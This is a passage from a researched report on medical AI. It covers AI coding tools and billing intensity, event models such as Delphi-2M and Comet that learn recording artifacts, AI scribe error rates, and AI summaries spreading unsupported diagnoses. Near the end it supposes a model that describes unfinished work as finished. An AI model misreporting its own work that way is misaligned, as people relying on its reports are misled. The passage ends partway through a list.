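A second BCBSA study, published in September 2026, estimates that more complex coding of hospital stays added $942 million to member companies' spending in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial blockage of the intestines rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose by 33%. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), BCBSA noted that a single laboratory value can be enough to support some secondary diagnoses, which makes them easy for AI to find.

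Neither study shows how much of the increase AI caused. The March report infers a link from timing, vendors' announcements and surveys of AI use, without comparing each hospital before and after it installed a tool. According to Bot Mutiny, a BCBSA executive told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI appears to be "playing a role".

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's (PHTI) *Administrative AI* (2026) concludes more firmly that providers' use of AI is raising billing intensity and medical spending. The report summarizes a January 2026 workshop of hospital leaders, insurers, technology developers, investors and federal officials. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell who supported which claim. But Advisory Board (2026) quotes the institute's director as saying that investors, insurers and providers all privately agreed that scribes increase coding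 intensity. A year earlier, PHTI's *Expert taskforce explores potential for AI-enabled technologies* had called the tools' financial impact unclear.

The size of the effect on doctors' income is still uncertain. PHTI describes a health system where bills for the highest level of visit rose by 5% and bills for the next level by 7% among established patients, bringing in an average of $1,004 more per provider each month. That figure comes from a case study on the website of Suki, a company that sells scribes. Advisory Board cites a University of California, San Francisco study that found a gain of only about $3,000 a year. Some of the gain may also come from doctors seeing more patients in the time they save on notes.

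### Better records or inflated ones

Insurers pay the bills, so they have a financial interest in describing the extra codes as inflated. Gale (2025) reports in *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates* that large insurers such as Elevance Health and Centene have told investors that aggressive coding hurts their results. Some insurers now use software to lower the billed level automatically. Hospitals and billing companies have the opposite interest.

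Their main reply is that earlier coding was incomplete. Companies that sell the tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* includes the argument that some doctors billed too little because they feared breaking the law against false claims. The sepsis study supports the general point about missing codes, and insurers partly accept it. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reports that a BCBSA vice president conceded there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding more likely.

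Hospitals also say their patients are sicker, partly because simpler treatments have moved to outpatient clinics. This is a reasonable objection to the March report's cost estimate, which compares actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed the same. Any real increase in illness could therefore look like more intensive coding. But the AHA supports its case with a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. The index averages payment-category weights, and those categories depend on the codes, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

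Christopher Whaley, a health economist quoted by Bot Mutiny, suggests that both sides may be partly right. Many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had failed to record, but some make no difference to the patient's care. Those codes are accurate but don't indicate serious illness.

### Training on codes from before and after

The anemia figures show why the disagreement matters for models. Suppose the true rate of anemia stayed the same at the hospitals where the code grew fastest, and consider two extreme explanations for the rise in codes. Per 1,000 births:

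| | Old codes were incomplete | New codes are inflated |
|---|---|---|
| True cases each year | 123 | 40 |
| Codes in 2022 | 40 | 40 |
| Codes in 2025 | 123 | 123 |
| Cases without a code in 2022 | 83 | 0 |
| False codes in 2025 | 0 | 83 |

A model trained on the 2022 codes would predict 40 cases in 2025 and would appear to miss 83 when compared with the 2025 codes. If the old codes were incomplete, the model predicts too few cases, and retraining it on the new codes would fix this. If the new codes are inflated, the model's total was right and retraining would make it wrong. The billing claims look the same either way, so monitoring the model against later codes cannot show which is true.

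Under either explanation, the code's usefulness as a model input has changed. Even if every woman who had a transfusion also had the anemia code, at most 20% of women with the code had a transfusion in 2022 (0.8/4.0) and at most 10% in 2025 (1.2/12.3). A model trained on the earlier births would overestimate how often women with the code needed a transfusion in the later ones.

Combining data from both periods doesn't solve the problem, because similar patients would have different codes depending on the year and the hospital. As with the X-ray models that recognized the hospital, the model could predict the code well by learning where and when staff used it rather than who was ill.

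Uneven adoption of AI coding tools could also put some patients at a disadvantage. PHTI notes that providers without these tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. If a program used coded illness to decide who gets extra help, these providers' patients could look healthier than equally sick patients at a large hospital with the software. This would resemble the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found with costs, and it could arise even if every AI-assisted code were correct.

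Developers can avoid some of this by defining anemia from hemoglobin results instead of codes, though only for patients who had the test. For other conditions, they could estimate s and f before and after the software arrived by having clinicians review a random sample of charts from the same hospitals in each period, including patients without the code. The reviewers would need evidence beyond the notes, such as test results, because a scribe's mistake could affect both the note and the code. PHTI also suggests requiring providers to disclose when AI helped produce a code. The proposal is meant for insurers and regulators, but it would also show developers when a code may have started to mean something else.

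## Disease-history models that learned where diagnoses were recorded

A chart review or a hemoglobin test can check one diagnosis at a time, but medical event models predict hundreds at once, so nobody can check every code this way. These models also tend to combine data from several sources, and a code may be missing only because the data from one source is missing.

The best-documented case is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and links their health records. When they audited the model, they found large traces of how the data were collected.

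### A life as a list of codes

Delphi-2M represents each person's life as a list of tokens, each paired with the person's age in days. Most tokens are three-character ICD codes, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes. Each code appears only once, at the age of the first recorded diagnosis. Death also has a token. Other tokens give the person's sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, which the model uses but doesn't predict.

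A healthy person can go decades without a diagnosis while their risk of disease changes. The developers therefore insert "no event" tokens into each history at random, about one every five years, so the model can update its predictions.

The design is a modified GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with only 2.2 million parameters. Unlike GPT-2, it also predicts when the next token will come. It gives each possible event i a rate, λᵢ, and the rates add up to Λ. Then:

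P(next event is j) = λⱼ ÷ Λ

average wait for the next event = 1 ÷ Λ

Suppose the yearly rates for a 60-year-old are 0.04 for high blood pressure, 0.01 for diabetes and 0.35 for everything else, including "no event". The total is 0.40, so the average wait is 2.5 years, and high blood pressure has a 10% chance of coming next. To simulate a future, the software draws an event and a waiting time from these rates, adds them to the history and repeats.

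Training uses one loss for the event and another for the waiting time, T. Added together, they simplify to:

loss = ΛT − log λⱼ

The first term penalizes high predicted rates during periods with no recorded events, so these periods push the rates down whether the person was healthy or the records were missing. The second term rewards a high predicted rate for the event that came next.

### Ten times the rate

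UK Biobank gets diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practices, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries. Self-reports and general practice records contain mostly common conditions, while hospital records add severe ones such as heart attacks and septicemia. Some sources were unavailable for some people or periods. These gaps resemble the informative blanks in a table, but a single missing source can remove many diagnoses at once.

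Delphi-2M's input doesn't include the source of each diagnosis. To test whether the model had learned to infer the source anyway, Shmatko and colleagues measured how exclusive each disease was to hospital records and compared the model's predictions for people with and without other hospital records. For diseases found only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who had other hospital records. For septicemia, where hospitals record 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher in this group.

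A second check measured how much each diagnosis influenced the predictions for others. The researchers replaced tokens in a person's history with "no event" and recorded how the predictions changed. They then grouped diseases by source, using those for which a single source supplied more than 65% of the records. Diagnoses influenced predictions more strongly for diseases from the same source.

Missing hospital records can produce such a gap by themselves. Suppose 1,000 people all have a 2% risk of septicemia, but the database has hospital records for only 500 of them. Of those 500, 300 already have another hospital diagnosis, and 6 of the 300 get a septicemia code. The other 200 get 4 codes. The 500 people without hospital records get none, because their septicemia can't appear in the data. The recorded rate is 2% for people with another hospital diagnosis and 0.57% (4 of 700) for everyone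 else, so a model would learn that septicemia is 3.5 times as likely after a hospital diagnosis, even though everyone's risk is the same.

Some of the association is probably genuine. People who have been in the hospital are sicker on average, and surgery and catheters can lead to infection. Diseases found only in hospital records also tend to be severe, so they would cluster in the same patients even if the data were complete. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some links may reflect real patterns of illness and diagnosis, but conclude that others appear to be artifacts of incomplete data. The factors of ten and eight don't show how much of the association comes from illness and how much from missing records. Repeating the comparison only among people with complete hospital records would remove the part due to missing data.

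In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) looked inside a similar model. It has about as many parameters as Delphi-2M and also uses UK Biobank diagnoses, but it predicts hidden codes from the codes before and after them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The model had no information about the sources of the diagnosis records, but some features tracked those sources.

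One feature responded to diagnoses dated July 1, apparently because that date is used when the real one is unknown. Self-reported diagnoses accounted for 98.6% of its activity. The feature switched off every time the researchers moved these diagnoses to June 15, and it switched on in 90.6% of cases when they moved other diagnoses to July 1. Delphi-2M receives ages rather than calendar dates, so it may not have learned this pattern.

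Antal and colleagues also used their model's internal state to identify patients whose prescriptions suggested treatment-resistant depression. One of the ten influential features they highlight reflects diagnoses from general practice, and it lowers a patient's score. This suggests that recording patterns can carry over into a new task, but the evidence is thin because the classifier was weak (AUROC 0.64) and the feature appeared in only one of three runs of the autoencoder.

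### Nobody dies before joining

The audit also found that Delphi-2M greatly underestimates mortality at younger ages. Most participants joined UK Biobank between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data include their earlier illnesses but no deaths from before they joined. Tom Fitzgerald, one of the developers, told Diagnostics World News (2025) that this "immortality bias" makes the model resist "allowing anyone to die before the age of 40." The bias also affects diseases that are often fatal, such as cancer, because only survivors could join.

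UK Biobank has no recorded deaths before recruitment, so recorded mortality jumps from zero just when participants' weight, smoking and drinking were recorded. A model could therefore learn that these measurements raise the risk of death, regardless of their values. To prevent this, the developers moved the tokens for these measurements by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. The measurements then no longer coincide with the jump in mortality, although moving them doesn't restore the missing earlier deaths. The developers think the change probably also weakens what the model learns about the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

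### What the Danish test can rule out

Shmatko and colleagues then tested Delphi-2M on 1.93 million Danes without retraining it. The model used diagnoses up to the start of 2016 to predict those recorded in 2017. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank participants. Diseases that were easier to predict in one country tended to be easier to predict in the other (correlation 0.76).

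The Danish result is good evidence that Delphi-2M didn't rely mainly on quirks of UK Biobank. If it had, its performance should have fallen much further in a country with a different health system and different records. Some of the fall may have come from missing information rather than those quirks, because the Danish data didn't cover smoking, drinking or weight.

But the external test could easily have missed the hospital pattern because, as with chest drains, the shortcut would work in both places. The Danish diagnoses came from a national register of hospital care. People who have been in the hospital are more likely to return and receive another diagnosis there, so giving them higher rates would still help to rank patients correctly.

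The AUROC measures only ranking, so it could also fail to reflect large errors in the predicted rates, such as a tenfold overestimate of septicemia for every Dane with a hospital diagnosis. *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank* describes a related problem in another model trained on hospital records, which had an AUROC of about 0.95 but often gave correct diagnoses probabilities too low to cross the usual thresholds.

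The average covers 796 diagnoses, so it could hide large losses for some of them. Everyone in the test was between 50 and 80, so the test couldn't reveal the missing deaths among younger people.

A more basic limit is that the tests in both countries treated recorded diagnoses as the correct answers. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *The Label Is Not the Disease*. They studied 186,449 UK Biobank participants who all had blood tests when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among those whose results were in the diabetic range, 19% had no earlier record of diabetes. The equivalent figures were 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anemia.

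Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should get a blood test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on blood test results. For anemia, finding one case took 15 tests with the models trained on diagnoses, 11 with the models trained on test results, and 33 when choosing people at random.

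The researchers also trained a model to predict anemia diagnoses recorded in the next five years. Of the models trained on four different outcomes, it had the highest AUROC for those diagnoses but was the worst at identifying people whose hemoglobin was already low. A developer who used that AUROC to choose a model for finding existing anemia would therefore have picked the wrong one.

A single abnormal result isn't a diagnosis, so a doctor may reasonably decide not to record a borderline value. But when Jeong and colleagues used a stricter threshold for anemia, the disadvantage of training on recorded diagnoses grew. The problem also depends on the disease. Doctors record diabetes fairly quickly, so later diabetes codes were a reasonable substitute for the blood test. These were conventional models rather than event models like Delphi-2M, but they used the same biobank, and Delphi-2M learns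 from the same kind of recorded diagnoses.

### Synthetic histories

Delphi-2M can also generate complete life histories, starting from birth with a randomly assigned sex. Shmatko and colleagues generated 400,000 of them and trained a new model only on these. On real UK Biobank participants, the new model had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with about 0.76 for the original. They found that the synthetic histories were no more similar to the training data than those of other real participants, and suggest that such histories could help others train models with less risk to privacy.

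The high score shows that the synthetic data preserve most of the useful patterns, but they probably preserve the artifacts too. Once a simulated person gets a diagnosis typical of hospital records, that person's rates of other such diagnoses rise. Some histories would then have many hospital diagnoses and others almost none, as in the real data. A model trained on these histories could learn the split as if it were a fact about disease. Testing it on UK Biobank participants wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same split helps predict their records.

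The mistake would also be harder to trace. Researchers with access to UK Biobank can look up where a diagnosis came from and which sources are missing. A synthetic diagnosis has only a code and an age, because no hospital or general practice recorded it. The histories would also contain too few early deaths, and users might not know that recruitment was the reason. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, a review of models that simulate patients, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that realistic simulation makes it easier to produce histories that look plausible but aren't clinically valid. Anyone sharing synthetic histories could reduce this risk by publishing the original model's audit with them.

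### The models built on Epic's records

Much larger event models use Cosmos, a database that pools the records of more than 300 million patients from health systems running Epic's software. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) introduced the first, Comet, in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, using the records of 118 million adults, which contain 115 billion medical events. The largest version has a billion parameters, about 450 times as many as Delphi-2M.

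Besides diagnoses, Comet's tokens include the type of visit, the department, medication orders, laboratory results, the time between events and the procedures billed, including the codes that set the level of an office visit. Payment incentives can therefore affect what the model learns.

Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat specialized models trained separately for each task. For example, its AUROC for predicting 30-day readmission was 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the best specialized model. It did worse than specialized models at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol.

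Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain documentation errors, that patients may get care elsewhere that Cosmos doesn't record, and that outcomes defined by codes don't always match what happened. The time tokens are partly a response to the gaps, because they let the model "read and generate patterns of absent data". That may help it handle unrecorded care, but it also means the model learns when patients tend to disappear from the records.

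Waxler and colleagues also raise the possibility that Comet's predictions reflect doctors' existing suspicions. In one test, Comet often flagged liver, pancreatic or rheumatic diseases weeks before the first diagnosis. They note that their analysis can't show whether it flagged the diseases before doctors suspected them or based on signs that doctors were already investigating.

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes Comet's successor, which has 4.3 billion parameters and uses the records of 191 million patients, including children. The new model fixes some timing problems. Comet's histories placed laboratory results at the time staff took the sample, before anyone could have known them. The new model gets one token when staff take the sample and another when the result arrives. This keeps results from appearing in the history too early, but the first token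 also explicitly records the decision to test.

Similarly, when Comet predicted the length of a hospital stay, it received the patient's main diagnosis, which staff may not know at admission. The new model doesn't receive the diagnosis, but its average error is slightly lower (2.77 days versus 2.85).

The new model also predicts death, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the year after an outpatient visit. But Cosmos captures deaths in health care facilities more reliably than deaths at home, so the model partly learns whose death is likely to be recorded. If it correctly predicts a death that nobody reports to the health system, the test counts the prediction as wrong. Nagarathnam and colleagues added tokens for the time after a patient's last recorded event. These help to distinguish a recorded death from a record that stops, but they don't show whether the patient was still alive.

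Neither paper reports an audit like the one for Delphi-2M or tests how predictions change with a health system's coding habits. Both teams split patients at random, so the test patients came from the same health systems and years as the training patients. Waxler and colleagues leave testing on later years to future work, and Nagarathnam and colleagues call for testing in new settings. With records from so many health systems, an obvious next step would be to train on some systems and test on the others.

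### Whether larger models learn the habits better

Even a small model can learn recording habits, as Delphi-2M did with 2.2 million parameters. The clearest evidence on what scale adds comes from the three sizes of Comet, which share the same data and tokens. The larger versions, which also trained for longer, were consistently better at predicting which diagnoses, medications, laboratory tests and procedures staff would record during a visit. Scale therefore helps a model learn what staff will do, in addition to anything it learns about disease.

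Comparing the largest Comet with its successor supports the same conclusion. The first three rows report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the events that occurred and makes fewer false predictions.

| Prediction | Largest Comet | Curiosity-0826-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests during an office visit | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Medication orders during an office visit | 0.25 | 0.32 |
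| Procedures during a hospital stay | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Readmission within 30 days (AUROC) | 0.77 | 0.80 |

By contrast, the AUROC for predicting six new diseases within two years changed little, from 1.7% lower for asthma to 1.9% higher. The new model was much better at predicting staff actions but only slightly better, if at all, at predicting new diseases. Nagarathnam and colleagues changed the data, tokens and training as well as the model's size, so size may not explain the difference.

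The new model also reduced the error in predicting cholesterol and blood sugar results by 18% to 46%. These values don't depend on coding, so the improvement extends beyond predicting what gets coded. However, it also divides test results into finer categories, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

Scale could reduce some artifacts if it brings more variety. When Pike trained models on many hospitals, measurement patterns helped them at hospitals they had not seen. A habit found at only one clinic should also matter less among hundreds of health systems. But a large model may also be able to tell the health systems apart. Comet's tokens include departments, visit types and billed procedures, which together could identify a health system much as a scanner identified a hospital. The model could then learn each system's habits separately, which would improve its scores within Cosmos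 but might not help elsewhere.

Comparing the three Comet sizes could help show what larger models learn about a disease such as anemia. Researchers could score each size against later anemia codes and against hemoglobin results from people tested regardless of symptoms. If larger models improved equally on both, they would be learning more about the disease, whereas improvement mainly on the codes would mean they were learning who gets a diagnosis.

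## Notes written by AI and read by other models

The habits described so far come mostly from people and their templates, but AI now writes part of the record too. Ambient scribes draft notes from consultations, and summarizers condense existing charts. Other models then read these notes and summaries, so patterns in AI-written text can spread in the same way as a hospital's documentation habits.

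### How much AI writes

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) estimates that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic's software had adopted an AI scribe by June 2025. The figure includes every hospital in any health system that had installed or was installing one, so it doesn't show how many notes scribes draft. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024. The share using it to summarize charts rose from 12% to 28%. In the UK, about 40% of general practitioners say they use scribes, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*.

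Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that only 32% of AI scribe users at five US sites used the tool in more than half of their visits. Still, *Beyond human ears* describes one health system where over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million encounters within 14 months. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* explains that scribes can also draft referral and discharge letters and fill in parts of the EHR directly.

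### Longer, tidier and more alike

AI scribes usually make notes longer. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports increases of 30 to 50 words per note in some studies, and *For the record*, a review from September 2026, found that notes grew while the share typed by clinicians fell. But in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe. Notes written without one averaged about 11,000 characters, so the scribe may have replaced some long templates.

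AI notes also differ in structure. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. On a five-point scale, AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes for organization (4.67 versus 3.89) and thoroughness (4.56 versus 3.94), but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 versus 4.83).

*Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that 59 doctors and four language models wrote about the same two psychiatric cases. The models' notes were longer and more repetitive, with a smaller vocabulary and a uniform, template-like style. Commercial AI scribes may write differently, since the study used general-purpose models working from written cases, and each model wrote only a few notes. If commercial scribes write the same way, hospitals will accumulate more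 of the near-identical text that language models tend to memorize.

Clinicians are supposed to correct AI-drafted notes before signing them. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, they added a median of 50 words per draft and deleted a median of zero. Overall, they deleted about 5% of the scribe's words. This could mean that the drafts were accurate but incomplete, or that clinicians are better at noticing omissions than errors. Clinicians cut more in the 200 notes examined in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, where they often shortened, moved or removed details about patients' social circumstances, such as transport problems.

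### Counting errors in three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations: 57 recorded consultations between UK doctors and actors, 45 simulated US visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Two scribes received audio. The third received transcripts and wrote each note in two formats, bringing the total to 565 notes.

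The researchers used language models to find and check errors. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for a specific kind of error on each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors on the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately compared each proposed error with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject the proposed error if they could defend that decision. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled disagreements.

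Only 618 proposed errors survived, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Some of the 618 were found on more than one pass, and the researchers estimate that about 265 were distinct. These repeats don't affect the share of notes with an error.

Some of the errors were dangerous. One note halved a prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another listed an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, though the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. For ten consultations without a physical examination, two of the scribes recorded patients' statements as examination findings. One note listed a heart tracing as done, though the patient still had to arrange it.

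Errors like the last two could mislead a model. An examination finding that nobody observed makes the field look complete, as a default value does. A model that uses staff actions as clues would count the heart tracing as performed.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues rechecked the proposed errors in 115 notes with a more inclusive instruction to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing.

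| Model checking the errors | Instruction | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accept if worth correcting | 96.5% |

Clinicians' checks support the accepted errors but don't show which standard is right. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, without knowing which errors had been accepted. Either the models were stricter than clinicians would be, or clinicians tend to agree with anything they are asked to check.

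Physicians who reviewed their own scribe's notes were less critical. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians reviewed 356 notes. According to Medical Economics (2026), the physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%, but considered 94.7% free of significant errors.

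Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) for a finding that 1.47% of AI-written sentences contained invented content. If such errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰), which is much closer to the figure of one note in three.

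The scribes in the test had no access to patient records, which some hospital systems use to fill in names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The test didn't measure how many errors a doctor would catch before signing, or include doctors' own notes for comparison, so it doesn't show that scribes make records less accurate. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, but they used none of its products for the measurements and published their prompts.

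### AI summaries inserted into old charts

In their November 2026 paper *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci test what happens when another model reads AI-written text. They took 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, whose notes predate language models, so the only AI text in the charts was what they had added. A reader model received all the notes written before discharge and wrote the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the result against the clinician's version.

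In the first experiment, the researchers inserted extra notes of about 200 words at random points in each chart. If a chart has W words and the inserted text should make up a share d of the final version, then:

words to insert = W × d ÷ (1 − d)

A 6,000-word chart needs 2,000 words of inserted notes for them to make up a quarter of the final text, and 6,000 for them to make up half. The inserted notes were AI summaries of the chart up to that point, text copied from earlier notes, or templates with no facts about the patient. All three types had the same lengths and positions, so length alone couldn't explain any difference between them.

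The main model used to read the charts was Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model from Google. Its rated accuracy on the original charts averaged 2.66 on a five-point scale. When inserted text made up half of the chart, its accuracy was 0.47 points lower with AI summaries than with copied snippets, and 0.43 points lower than with templates. Copied snippets and templates tended to leave its output about as good as it was on the original charts.

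The researchers then checked whether the AI's wording or the content of its summaries was responsible. They had Qwen3.8-27B rewrite text copied from problem lists and similar sections in its own words, keeping the facts and roughly the same length. This table shows the changes in rated accuracy:

| Inserted share of the chart | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-reworded text compared with the copied original | −0.02 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
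| AI summaries compared with AI-reworded text | +0.13 | −0.16 | −0.35 |

Rewording had no clear effect, but all three differences in the second row are statistically significant, so the effect comes from what the summaries contain. In small amounts, the summaries even seem to have helped slightly.

When AI summaries made up a quarter of the chart, the reader's output contained about four more claims than with copied problem lists. The share of claims that the clinician's version supported fell by 3.7 percentage points, while the share that contradicted it barely changed. The reader therefore seems to have gone wrong mostly by adding details that the clinician had left out, though some of these may have been true. The AI summaries were written under instructions to favor supporting detail over repeating the main points, so a tool designed to be brief might have less effect.

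The effect was consistent but modest. When a quarter of the chart was inserted text, textual similarity to the clinician's version fell for all seven readers, by 0.66 to 1.13 points out of 100. One of the readers was Qwen3.8-27B, and reading its own summaries neither reduced nor increased the effect. When half the chart was inserted text, the main reader's rated accuracy fell by only about half as much as it usually varies between two attempts at the same summary.

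### An unconfirmed diagnosis that spreads

The second experiment concerned a diagnostic overcall, an unsupported possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. In an example from Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, a doctor mentions a cancer's return only because the patient keeps asking about it, and writes that it is unlikely. An AI system might record the return as a possibility that doctors are actively considering.

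For each test, the researchers chose a diagnosis that seemed absent from the patient's record. Qwen3.8-27B reworded a passage from one of the notes, then wrote a second version that also mentioned the diagnosis as possible or not excluded. The two charts differed only in that mention. An overcall counted as spreading if the diagnosis appeared in the reader's summary of the second chart but not in its summary of the first.

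The main reader repeated 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, but the difference was not statistically significant. For five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. When they repeated a diagnosis, they almost always kept it as a possibility rather than stating it as confirmed.

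The problem didn't show up in overall quality scores. Only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a significant change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. The copied diabetes diagnosis also barely changed an average score, but in this case the researchers knew exactly which statement to look for.

The readers may have done nothing wrong. Their instructions were to write only from the notes and to keep uncertain findings uncertain, and a reader cannot tell that a possible diagnosis in the chart is unsupported. The two readers with the most accurate summaries of the original charts also repeated overcalls most often. Better readers may therefore not solve the problem, and preventing the false entry may be more effective.

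The rates depend on how realistic the insertions were. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of them and judged only 14 to be genuine overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 spread, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases that had and hadn't spread, so the 7 of 14 isn't an estimate of how often overcalls spread.

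About 95% of the insertions also used the formal title of a diagnosis code, which doctors don't usually use. When a different model wrote shorter insertions, the main reader's rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%. The researchers tested only open models they could run themselves, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

The experiment also covered only one round of reading and writing. If each new summary used only the previous one and repeated 24.6% of its overcalls, about 6% would remain after two rounds. But real charts keep the original note, so later readers can repeat an overcall that an earlier summary left out.

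### Reading AI text and training on it

In these experiments, the models read the AI text but didn't train on it, so removing it from the charts would remove the effect. Training on AI text can do more lasting harm. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci cite earlier research showing that models get worse over successive generations when they train on their own output.

One reason is that rare facts can disappear by chance. Suppose that one in 1,000 notes mentions a rare disease, and a model learns this rate perfectly. If it generates 1,000 new notes, there is a 37% chance that none will mention the disease (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In that case, a second model trained only on the new notes couldn't learn about the disease, and neither could a model trained only on the second model's output.

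It is less clear how much this matters for clinical notes. Training on Delphi-2M's synthetic histories reduced accuracy only slightly, but that test covered a single generation and used lists of codes rather than text.

Hospital notes also differ from a closed loop because a scribe works from a new conversation each time, and clinicians add more facts when they edit. This new information should slow the loss of rare information, but it protects less against consistent errors. If scribes regularly record planned tests as completed and doctors sign the notes, a model trained on them can learn to do the same.

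### Labeling where text came from

A provenance label records the origin of a piece of text. For an AI draft, it could name the tool and its source, such as a conversation or earlier notes, and mark what the clinician changed. Some of this information already exists, as in Epic's log of each note's sources. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the scribe's vendor calculated how much of each draft remained:

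share retained = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted ÷ words in the final note)

If a doctor adds 50 words to a 168-word draft and deletes nothing, the share retained is 1 − 50/218, or 77%. But this figure doesn't show which words came from the scribe, so a reader can't use it to judge a particular sentence. Because of technical problems, the vendor could also supply figures for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes.

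The rewording experiment suggests that labeling text only as AI-written would be too crude, since AI wording by itself made no clear difference. In the overcall experiment, the passages with and without the unsupported diagnosis would both have had this label.

Naming each note's source would be more useful. A summary of the chart should contain no new observations, so software could leave it out and give the reader the original notes. An AI scribe's draft may be the only account of a consultation, so removing it could lose important facts. If a note lists a possible diagnosis, a link to the conversation or test result behind it would let a reader check whether a doctor had considered it.

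The experiments didn't test whether readers do better with labels. The ventilator study offers some indirect evidence that they do, because separating old sentences from new ones improved its estimated results. A more direct test would repeat the overcall experiment with and without source labels.

Labels would also let developers exclude AI text from training data or give it less weight. But labels can't restore what a scribe left out, and automated checks are poor at finding such omissions. In a companion study by Fox and colleagues, language models reliably detected added or altered content in a note but were close to chance at detecting missing facts.

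A label that marks notes as AI-written could become a new shortcut. After adjustment for other differences, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* found AI scribes at 70.2% of nonprofit hospitals using Epic's software and 28.8% of for-profit ones. A model trained on labeled notes from both could use the label to infer the kind of hospital, and then anything else that differs between the two kinds. Developers may therefore want to use labels to select and check training data but withhold the labels from models that predict patients' outcomes.

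## Whether record-keeping habits become general dispositions of language models

If a model that learned from clinical notes to record planned tests as completed also described unfinished work as finished when reporting on a software project, the habit would have become a disposition, a tendency that shows across many tasks, including tasks unlike those in the training data. Three claims need separating here, because evidence for a weaker one doesn't establish a stronger one:

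- A model uses an artifact to predict something.
- A model reproduces the record's style and assumptions when it writes or reasons about patients.
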